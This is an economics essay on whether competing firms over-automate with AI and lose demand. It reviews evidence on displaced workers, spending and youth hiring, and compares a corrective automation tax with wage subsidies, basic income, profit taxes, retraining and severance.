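Firms may also automate to avoid paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a machine operator earns $60,000 because her union bargained for good pay, and would earn and produce $45,000 anywhere else. A machine that does her work for $55,000 saves the firm $5,000. But the economy uses $55,000 of resources to free a worker who then produces only $45,000, so it is $10,000 poorer. Economists call the extra $15,000 in her pay a rent, and they call its loss through automation rent dissipation. The real loss in the seven-firm example was of this kind.

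A related complaint is that many machines barely raise productivity. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) reported Acemoglu and Restrepo's conclusion that automation since the 1980s had worsened inequality, held back wages and harmed productivity. A machine that costs $44,000 and replaces a $45,000 worker makes the product hardly any cheaper, so it creates almost no new demand for labour. Society is still $1,000 better off if the worker soon produces $45,000 somewhere else, but even a small side effect could outweigh that gain.

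In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) describe a side effect of automating junior tasks. People earn less early in their careers and more later, which makes careers that require long experience less attractive and leaves the economy with fewer experienced workers. In their model, automation that is only just worth adopting lowers long-run output, while sufficiently productive automation raises it. A modest tax would mostly stop the kind that lowers output, because a firm that saves only $1,000 by replacing a worker would drop the plan at a much lower tax than a firm that saves $30,000.

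## What earlier automation waves and current data show

Automation can hurt other firms through lost spending only if it puts people out of work, those people stay poorer for some time, and nobody else makes up for what they stop buying. Economists have measured each of these, though mostly by studying telephone exchanges, robots and factory closures.

### Operators, weavers and robots

In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that had switched with cities that had not. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Young women who reached working age after the change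 were as likely to have a job as those in other cities, because clerical and service work grew. But a decade later, the former operators were more likely than comparable women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

A city's job market can recover even when the people who lost their jobs do not. However, AT&T had few competitors, so its case is not evidence on whether competition makes firms automate too much.

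In Britain, wage growth lagged behind output growth for longer than a working life. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' Pause* that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose 46 percent, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent. Ricardo wrote his chapter on machinery in the middle of the first period. Some historians, including Gregory Clark, think wages grew faster than these figures suggest.

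In Britain, profits took a growing share of income for decades while output kept rising, which doesn't fit the prediction that shifting income from workers to owners shrinks the economy. In Allen's account, owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more machines and buildings, which eventually raised wages. Workers suffered during the transition, but there was no lasting shortage of demand.

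Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied industrial robots in 722 American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, from 1990 to 2007. They compared zones that specialised in robot-using industries with zones that did not. To separate the effects of robots from other troubles of American industry, they relied on robot adoption in the same industries in Europe. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42 percent.

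*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found no overall loss of jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014, although German factories had far more robots per worker than American ones. New service jobs fully replaced the lost manufacturing jobs. Most factory workers stayed with their employers, often doing different tasks. The losses fell on young people, whom the factories no longer hired. Much the same technology reduced employment in the United States but not in Germany, so an estimate from one place is a poor forecast for another.

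Over longer periods, new occupations have absorbed many people. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traced job titles in American census records and found that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician. Until 1980, much of this new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since then it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, so a clerk who loses her job may be unable to get professional work and unwilling to take a service job.

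They also used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from inventions that make its output more useful or valuable. The first kind reduced demand for the occupation's workers and the second kind raised it. The negative effect has grown over the past four decades, but the positive effect has not. This supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier reading of industry data, which was that displacement had sped up and new tasks were appearing more slowly.

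### How much displaced workers lose

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvania workers who had been with an employer for at least six years and left while it was cutting a large part of its staff, comparing them with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip before they left, then fell sharply. In the sixth year after leaving, they still earned less than the comparison group, by about 25 percent of their old pay.

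Laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter added up the losses of American men over the twenty years after a mass layoff, giving later years less weight. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Those losses are very roughly a tenth and a fifth of what they would otherwise have earned.

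These workers therefore recovered about 80 to 90 percent of their income over the long run. The displaced worker in the seven-firm example recovers 30 percent, which may be realistic for the first months but is much too low for two decades. But most people in these studies lost their jobs because their employer was in trouble, so they could still look for the same kind of work elsewhere. If software takes over an occupation everywhere, experience in it may be worth very little.

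Only a few studies follow workers whose own employer automated. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses Dutch records of firms' automation spending, which often comes in one large burst. Over the five years after a burst, the average worker already at the firm lost 9 percent of one year's pay, mostly by working fewer days. That average includes everyone who stayed, so those who left may have lost far more. As a group, the workers lost little because they usually did not lose their jobs to automation.

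How much displaced workers lose also depends on the country. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to seven European countries in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*. Displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much as those in Denmark and Sweden, chiefly because fewer of them found another job. Depending on the country, 40 to 95 percent of the fall in wages came from losing an employer that paid more than others would for the same worker. That part of their pay was a rent, like the machine operator's, so firms may often save more by automating than society does.

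People who never get a first job do not appear in any of these figures. The nearest evidence comes from students who graduate in a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian graduates. Those who graduated in a typical recession at first earned about 9 percent less than those who did not, and the gap took ten years to close.

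### How far spending falls

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, used bank account data from Americans who received unemployment benefits. Recipients' spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6 percent when they lost their jobs and by about another 12 percent when their benefits ran out. Most did not save for the second drop in income, even though they could see it coming months ahead. Benefits therefore do a good deal to support other firms' sales, but only until the payments end.

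What owners do with the money is harder to measure, because researchers must find people who became richer by chance. *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (Fagereng, Holm and Natvik, 2021) studies Norwegian lottery winners. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) studies Swedes whose shares happened to do well. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compares American counties with different amounts of share wealth.

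| Who became richer | How | Extra spending in a year per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegians with few liquid savings | Small lottery prize | About $1.00 |
| Norwegians with large liquid savings | Large lottery prize | Just under $0.50 |
| Poorer half of Swedes by wealth | Rising share prices | $0.23 |
| Richest 30 percent of Swedes | Rising share prices | $0.03 |
| American shareholders | Rising share prices | $0.03 |

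A dollar of share value is a claim on many years of profit, so the top and bottom rows are not directly comparable. If shares sell for twenty times yearly profits, a lasting increase of 5 cents in yearly profit raises their value by a dollar. American shareholders then spend about 3.2 cents more each year, which is nearly two thirds of the extra profit. Moving a dollar from someone in the top row to someone in the bottom row therefore does not mean that 97 cents of spending disappears.

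That figure fits the findings of *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004). The poorest fifth of American households saved less than 5 percent of their income, while the top 5 percent saved more than 40 percent. Saving rates also rose with lifetime income, which counts against Benzell's suspicion that the rich spend as large a share of their income as others over their lives.

A lasting shift of $1,000 from ordinary workers to wealthy owners might therefore cut consumption by about $350, if workers spend 95 percent of it and owners 60 percent. The difference could be larger for a sudden gain or loss that people expect to be temporary. The spending gap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument depends on exists, but it is much smaller than in their basic model, where owners spend nothing on the sector's products.

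### Whether other firms lose sales

When a factory dismisses many people, nearby shops lose customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot installed in the United States reduced employment in its commuting zone by about six jobs, including jobs at local businesses whose customers had become poorer. The national loss was smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot, mainly because people in other zones could buy the robot-made goods more cheaply. Job gains elsewhere therefore offset almost half of the local loss.

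Getting from the local figure to the national one requires a model, because a comparison between regions cannot capture effects that reach all of them. If cars get cheaper and buyers in every state spend the savings on restaurant meals, employment rises everywhere and the comparison misses it. It would also miss a national fall in spending.

Local job losses can also spread for reasons other than lower consumer spending. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2020), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, compared German regions that had a mass layoff with similar regions that did not. The affected regions went on to lose many more jobs than the plant that made the layoffs had cut, but the losses were heaviest at firms in the same broad industry as that plant. If lost wages were the main cause, hairdressers and supermarkets should have suffered most. The pattern fits better with firms losing suppliers,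 business customers or a shared pool of skilled workers.

A firm that automates can take sales from its competitors even if nobody spends less. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, examined about 55,000 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The buyers grew and hired more people, but their competitors shrank and overall industry employment fell. The competitors lost customers to cheaper producers, which is a normal result of market competition.

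None of these studies isolates the effect that matters most for the tax, the national loss of sales caused by displaced workers' lower spending. The evidence supports a local effect and suggests that part of it disappears at the national level.

### What AI has done to employment so far

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. They found no sign of widespread displacement.

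Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. There is no similar gap among workers over 35.

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, as did most other workers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, lost spending comes from dismissals. A graduate who works in a shop instead of becoming a junior programmer also spends less than she would have, but layoff counts do not include her.

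The number of such people is at most about 1.2 percent of the jobs in the sample. That would be the shortfall if AI caused the whole gap and none of the missing workers found other work. The calculation takes into account that exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of 22-to-25-year-olds in 2022, and that this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. The loss of pay would be smaller, because young workers earn less than average. Many of the missing workers have also found other work, since employment of this age group as a whole fell by only about 2 percent.

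AI may not have caused all of the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in a sample going back to 2018, in which employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for interest rates reduces the gap only to 17.8 points, but comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces it to 9.1 points. Further controls reduce it to 8.0 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

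Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive.

Records of how people use the AI model Claude show in which occupations it mostly does tasks for users and in which it mostly helps users do them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI mostly did the tasks. Where it mostly helped, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This difference points towards AI as a cause, since interest rates would not obviously produce it.

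They also found that exposed workers' base pay had hardly changed relative to other workers'. This matters because, in the earlier examples, firms automate too much only if pay does not fall far enough to keep people competitive with software. So far, American employers seem to be adjusting hiring rather than pay.

France looks similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined government hiring records with a Banque de France survey of how firms use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

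The number of permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, firms need fewer replacements, so part of the fall in hiring may come from young people staying in their jobs. According to the Banque de France summary of the study, firms that reported using AI intensively did not employ significantly fewer people in total than other firms.

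Canadian data offer less support for the idea that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain.

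In surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and others, more than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had not changed their employment over the previous three years (Lichtenberg, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, May 2026). Unemployment in America was 4.1 percent in October (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

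### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoff announcements look more alarming. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21 percent of all cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023.

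The monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November, when consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing it. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly because of AI. Such a plan is counted years before some of the jobs are cut.

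Meanwhile, employers announced 692,510 job cuts of all kinds in those eleven months, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Some companies may be citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since the total should have risen if AI had simply added to other layoffs. But the total could also have fallen because 2025 was unusual, with government cuts alone more than ten times as high.

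Companies have a motive to blame job cuts on AI, because investors would rather hear that a company has found a way to need fewer people than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many. In *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, said that mass replacement of workers was not visible in the labour data. The count of job cuts attributed to AI could also be too low, because a company that quietly stops hiring does not announce it.

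In March, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas used such figures to argue that firms were already heading for the trap. They wrote that companies laid off more than 100,000 technology workers in 2025 and cited AI as a main reason in over half of the cases. Challenger's figures do not support that share. In the first eleven months of 2025, technology companies announced 153,536 job cuts, while employers in all industries attributed 54,694 cuts to AI. Even if all the cuts attributed to AI had been in technology, they would have made up 36 percent of that industry's total.

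Even taken at face value, the 2026 layoffs would be too few to affect national spending much. If all 142,393 people had earned $100,000 a year, recovered 30 percent of it and would have spent 90 percent of the rest, their lost spending would come to about $9 billion a year, or 0.03 percent of American GDP.

### The model's own test: falling profits

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose falling profits during mass layoffs as a sign of the trap. Technology that lowers costs should normally raise profits, they argue, so a fall across competing firms would be hard to explain without lost demand. In March they wrote that displacement had not yet happened on the scale or at the speed this would require. The later American, French and Canadian studies don't test this prediction, because they measure jobs and hiring rather than competing firms' profits.

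Even a finding that profits fell as firms automated would be weak evidence of the demand externality, because profits can fall for another reason. Suppose in the paper's seven-firm example that AI costs as much as a worker but is 10 percent more productive, and that displaced workers spend exactly as much as before, so no demand is lost. Competition for market share still leads each firm to automate about 16 percent of its work, and its profit falls from 0.929 to 0.915.

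Ordinary price competition can have a similar effect. If every insurer spends heavily on the same software and then has to pass the savings on to customers, the insurers may end up worse off and their customers better off. Rising profits would not rule out the trap either, since profits rise in the original seven-firm example.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. AI is already replacing people there, and banks have to report a lot of data. But lost demand would be hard to find in these sectors because workers there, like the insurers' staff, buy little of what they help to produce.

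A better test would measure the loss in demand where displaced workers spend their money. Researchers could compare restaurants and shops in towns where employers had cut many jobs because of AI with those in similar towns, choosing businesses that had not changed their use of AI. They would still have to find out whether shops elsewhere had gained. Layoffs have been scattered so far, so there may be few towns to compare.

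### How much history can tell us about AI

People who think the economy will adjust usually point to farming, which employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent a century later. Lichtenberg reported that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that displaced farm workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals because human wants have no fixed limit. George also points out that spreadsheets eliminated about a million American bookkeeping jobs and created about 1.5 million for financial analysts. His firm has invested billions in AI companies, so his examples are worth checking, but they are broadly right.

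These are also examples of recovery at the national level. The bookkeeping example doesn't show whether any of the million bookkeepers became analysts, or what happened to the others. After the telephone exchanges changed over, the new jobs went mainly to the next generation of young women. These recoveries are a good reason to expect work to exist in thirty years, but a much weaker reason to expect a 45-year-old accountant who loses her job to keep up her spending next year.

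Farming's share of the workforce also fell slowly, by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year. Many farmers never had to change occupation, because their children took other jobs instead. AI could displace workers faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on one software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Companies take much longer than that to reorganise their work, and employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing in June 2026, so rapid progress in AI capabilities has not yet led to rapid displacement.

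The second reason for doubt is that AI could affect many kinds of work at once. Telephone operators replaced by automatic switches could become typists because the switches could not type. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite an estimate that about 80 percent of American workers have jobs that include tasks a language model could take over, though in most of these jobs it could not take over every task. If software improves at typing, bookkeeping and customer service at the same time, a person who loses one of these jobs cannot easily move to another. The economist Anton Korinek told The New York Times in February that if companies succeed in building AI as general as human intelligence, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". New kinds of work would then do little to help displaced workers, because machines could do that work too.

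The 10 percent rise in young Americans' employment in less exposed occupations suggests that some of them have moved to work that AI cannot do, such as jobs that need hands or a physical presence. How easily others can follow depends on how many need to move at once. The laid-off men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost twice as much in earnings when unemployment was high as when it was low. If AI displaced people quickly enough to push unemployment above 8 percent, each of them could expect to stay poorer for longer, and the spending lost per layoff would grow along with the number of layoffs.

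## The corrective tax compared with wage subsidies, transfers and profit taxes

A corrective tax charges each firm for the part of the lost spending per task, ℓ, that falls on its rivals:

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

A taxed firm that saves s per task automates until s − τ − ℓ/N = kα. If τ equals τ*, the left-hand side becomes s − ℓ, the amount the firms would weigh against integration costs if they decided together.

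In the seven-firm example ℓ is 0.35, so the tax is 0.30 per automated task, or $15,000 for a job that pays $50,000. Each firm then automates 0.35 of its work instead of 0.65 and pays 0.105 in tax.

Whether owners gain depends on how the government uses the tax revenue. If the government keeps it, each firm earns 0.885, which is below both the 0.945 it earns without the tax and the 0.929 it earned before AI. The government has to return 0.060 per firm to leave owners no worse off than without the tax, and it can give the remaining 0.045 to workers.

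The amount a firm gets back must not depend on how much it automates. If each firm receives a seventh of the tax revenue, it recovers a seventh of its own payments. Automation then falls only to 0.39, and the government would have to set the tax at 0.35 to reach the right level of automation.

The tax also has to be higher if AI is more productive than people, because firms then automate partly to take sales from one another. If AI is 10 percent more productive, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula adds 0.15 to the tax, for a total of 0.45, though the formula doesn't include what buyers gain from the extra output.

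### The cost of getting the rate wrong

The right tax depends heavily on η, the share of the lost wage that displaced workers recover.

| Income replaced (η) | Automated without a tax | Cooperative optimum | Correct tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | −0.09 (a subsidy) |

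Earlier studies of layoffs suggest that workers recover 80 to 90 percent of their income over twenty years, which would put the tax between 0.04 and 0.09.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax brings a substantial gain. The owners' loss per firm is (τ* − τ)²/2k, so a tax at half the correct rate, τ*, removes three quarters of that loss. A tax at twice the correct rate leaves the loss as large as it would be with no tax, because firms then automate too little by as much as they previously automated too much, and any higher tax makes the loss larger.

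If a government sets the tax at 0.30 and η is really 0.9, the tax is seven times its optimal level. For owners alone, the loss is 0.033 per firm, about 36 times the loss with no tax. If workers and outside buyers also count, and displaced workers earn their replacement income by producing something, the best automation rate is 0.60. The loss with the tax is then about five times the loss without it.

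Uncertainty about η is a reason for a lower tax, but not necessarily for no tax. A government that thinks η is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 should set the tax at 0.17, the average of the correct rates for those two values. Its expected loss is then 64 percent smaller than with no tax.

It makes sense to start with a low tax, because a tax that is too low always helps, while one that is too high may not. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan recommends starting a token tax at a low rate and raising it gradually with experience.

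### Paying firms to keep workers

A firm responds in the same way if the government pays it 0.30 for every task that a person still does. Automating a task now saves the firm only 0.40, because it also gives up the subsidy, and the firm again stops automating at 0.35.

The tax raises 0.105 in revenue per firm, while the subsidy costs the government 0.195. More than half of that cost, 0.105, pays for tasks that firms would have left to people anyway. The government spends 0.65, nearly two thirds of the wage, for each task it keeps from being automated.

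This does not necessarily make the subsidy worse for society, since the money goes to firms and the government can tax it back. A profit tax of about 16.5 percent would pay for the whole subsidy and, in the model, would not change how much firms automate. The government would also need only payroll records to run the subsidy, and would not have to decide what counts as automation.

But most taxes do some damage. If each dollar of revenue costs the economy an extra 20 cents, the subsidy's gain of 0.045 per firm shrinks to 0.006. The automation tax's gain grows to 0.066, because its revenue lets the government cut other taxes.

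The policies also differ in how many firms they attract. If it costs 0.9 to enter, the market supports eight firms under the subsidy when somebody else pays for it, and six under the tax when the government keeps the revenue.

A wage subsidy reduces automation less if workers capture it through higher pay. If pay rises by the full 0.30, employers' costs don't change, so firms automate 0.63 of their work, almost as much as without the subsidy. If pay rises by half the subsidy, they automate 0.49. Workers are better off in both cases, but the subsidy has become mainly a transfer. Employers are most likely to keep the subsidy where wages are slow to change, which is also where firms are most likely to automate too much.

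If the government raises the 0.195 per firm needed for the subsidy through an equal charge on each of the sector's original workers, those workers cut their spending on the sector by 0.68 in total. This nearly cancels the 0.735 of spending that slower automation preserves. Workers end up with 0.56 per firm, only slightly more than the 0.545 they have with no policy, and most of the benefit goes to owners.

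Governments already tax payrolls, which is the opposite of subsidising wages. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective US tax rate is 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent. If employers kept that whole saving, it would be equivalent to half of the 0.30 subsidy in the example and would remove three quarters of the owners' loss. Dynan and her co-authors warn that abolishing the taxes would also weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security and Medicare benefits by paying for them.

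*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also starts from the payroll tax that the government loses when a firm replaces an employee with AI. That tax pays for pensions and healthcare, and displaced workers may need more help just as the revenue falls. A payroll tax on AI would be the natural remedy, but AI has no payroll to measure, so the paper considers taxing AI-related profits or companies' use of AI instead.

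The Gulf Today opinion article *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026) favours a larger earned income tax credit, a US payment to low-paid workers. Because the credit goes to the worker, it reduces the firm's labour costs only if wages fall. If wages do not change, the worker is better off, but the firm has the same incentive to automate.

A subsidy can also depend on hours. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, employers cut hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits it with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme suits a temporary fall in demand better than a permanent change in what software can do.

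### Basic income and the firm's choice

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas represent it as an increase in A, the spending that does not depend on automation. If A rises from 10 to 11, each of the seven firms earns 0.143 more, however much it automates. Automating one more task still saves a firm 0.7 and costs it 0.05 in sales, so it automates 0.65 of its work, as before.

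They add that higher profits could attract more firms and so widen the over-automation wedge. The effect is tiny in the example, where raising A to 12 brings in an eighth firm and increases the wedge from 0.30 to 0.306.

Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for basic income, replies in Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs* that the conclusion was built into the assumption. He argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, wait for a better job or start a business, all of which would raise η. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result is not "a verdict on all UBI designs".

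Santens is right that the model rules out these responses. But the payment does not directly raise η, which measures how much of a lost wage the worker recovers. A worker who receives 0.20 with or without a job sees her income fall from 1.20 to 0.50 when she is dismissed, so she still loses 0.70. The payment could raise η only by increasing her later earnings, and it might reduce them instead if she chooses to work less.

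His evidence is a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu of the dividend that Alaska has paid its residents since 1982. They found no effect on total employment and some increase in part-time work. This suggests that such payments don't lead many people to give up work, but it does not show that laid-off workers find better jobs. Dynan and her co-authors also cite other economists who warn that most of the payments studied so far were small or made long ago.

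Many basic income proposals would fold existing programmes into the new payment, which could even widen the wedge if unemployment benefit were among them. If a third of the displaced worker's 0.30 comes from unemployment benefit, replacing that with a payment everyone gets would lower η to 0.20 and increase the wedge from 0.30 to 0.34.

The way a government pays for a basic income can lower the correct automation tax. If the government funds it with a 30 percent tax on all income, a displaced worker whose earnings fall by 0.70 pays 0.21 less in tax, so she loses only 0.49. The correct automation tax then drops from 0.30 to 0.21. A payment that shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar earned would have the same effect.

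Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also stress the source of funding, though their concern is inequality. If AI could do all essential work, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. A basic income would then have to draw on taxes on capital, since little labour income would be left to tax.

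### Supporting demand without slowing automation

Santens's more basic objection is that the harm comes from tying people's income to their jobs, not from automation itself. He wants automation to go as fast as it safely can, and he wants the tax to fund a dividend rather than to slow firms down.

The example supports his view about demand. If owners pay a fixed 0.21 per firm to the sector's workers, whether displaced or not, workers' income rises to 0.755 and total spending to 12.64. These are the same levels as under the corrective tax, but firms still automate 0.65 of their work.

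Owners, however, keep only 0.840 per firm, compared with 0.990 under a tax whose revenue goes back to them. The difference of 0.15 per firm, or 1.05 for all seven, is the real loss calculated earlier. It arises because displaced workers produce less than they used to, and a transfer can replace their spending but not the lost output.

A basic income is also an expensive way to support demand. Dynan and her co-authors calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

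### Taxing or sharing profits

A proportional profit tax does not change which tasks a firm automates, because it takes the same share of profit whatever the firm chooses. At a 30 percent rate, automating a task that would add 0.10 to profit before tax still adds 0.07 after tax, and automating a task that would lower profit still lowers it. The tax raises 0.28 per firm and leaves automation at 0.65.

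Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a different result for profit sharing, in which firms give part of their profits to workers. When one firm automates more, its rivals' profits fall, so workers receive less and buy less. The firm therefore bears a little more of the harm it causes. If firms share 30 percent of profits, automation falls from 0.65 to 0.64.

A 30 percent profit tax that the government pays out to workers moves the same money between the same people as profit sharing at that rate, so it should lower automation by the same small amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find no effect from the tax because they treat the government's payments as fixed but let profit-sharing payments vary with profits.

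No firm would voluntarily share profits to raise demand, because it would get back only about 7 cents of each dollar it shared. Workers spend half of each shared dollar in the sector, and one firm receives a seventh of that.

A profit tax reduces automation much more if firms cannot deduct the full cost of automating. If the 30 percent tax allows no deduction for integration costs, the firm pays tax on its savings but bears those costs in full, so it automates only 0.455 of its work. Actual tax systems usually let firms deduct an investment at once or over several years, so the tax has a much smaller effect. Proposals to end immediate deductions for automation equipment would therefore slow automation, while a higher tax rate on profits might not.

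Dynan and her co-authors expect higher taxes on capital to reduce saving, investment and growth, effects that the model leaves out. They also discuss public ownership of company shares. This gives the public part of the profits but, like profit sharing, hardly changes a firm's decision whether to automate the next task.

### Retraining, wage insurance and severance

Retraining works by raising η. If it doubles η to 0.6, workers' income rises from 0.545 to 0.731 per firm and owners' profit rises from 0.945 to 1.039, before subtracting the cost of the training. Owners would be better off than under the best possible tax without retraining, and workers would be nearly as well off.

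This raises automation slightly, from 0.65 to 0.67, because each firm loses fewer sales when it dismisses a worker. The wedge still narrows because the cooperative optimum rises much more, from 0.35 to 0.50.

Few training programmes could achieve so much. American government programmes have a mixed record in the research that Dynan and her co-authors review. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for industries short of workers produce large, lasting gains in earnings. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the scheme for workers who lost jobs to imports, training raised earnings over the following decade, but the gain had faded by the end of it. The United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services, relative to GDP, as the average for advanced economies.

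Rajan suggests a tax credit for employers who train workers. An employer could use a third of the credit for each year the worker stayed employed, even at another firm, so the credit would reward training that leads to a job. Governments could allow AI users to set the credit only against a token tax.

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between her old wage and her new one. Under the trade scheme, workers aged 50 and over received half of the difference for up to two years. A worker whose income fell from 1 to 0.30 would get 0.35. While the payments lasted, they would raise η to 0.65 and cut the correct automation tax to 0.15. The insurance would cost 0.24 per firm, more than twice what the corrective tax raises in the basic example.

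Workers receive wage insurance only after they find a job, so it encourages them to return to work, but it also weakens their reason to look for a better-paid job. In the studies Dynan and her co-authors cite, eligible workers were more likely to be employed than similar ineligible workers, and their long-run earnings were about the same. The scheme has lapsed, and people who lost jobs after June 2022 cannot claim it.

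Unemployment benefit also raises η, but in most American states it replaces only about half of the old wage for 26 weeks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden had introduced a bill to extend the benefit to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps. A longer benefit would support spending for longer, but it could also delay job search, since unemployed people tend to search harder as their benefits run out.

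Severance pay raises the cost of dismissing a worker and replaces part of her lost income. If firms have to pay 0.30 for each displaced worker, they automate 0.37 of their work. Workers' income rises to 0.851 per firm, while owners earn 0.934, only 0.011 less than with no policy. Owners lose so little because workers spend half of the severance on the firms' products.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count severance among the remedies that only narrow the wedge. With severance at 0.30, the firms would still earn more if they all automated less. But that comparison counts severance as a cost to owners and ignores what workers receive.

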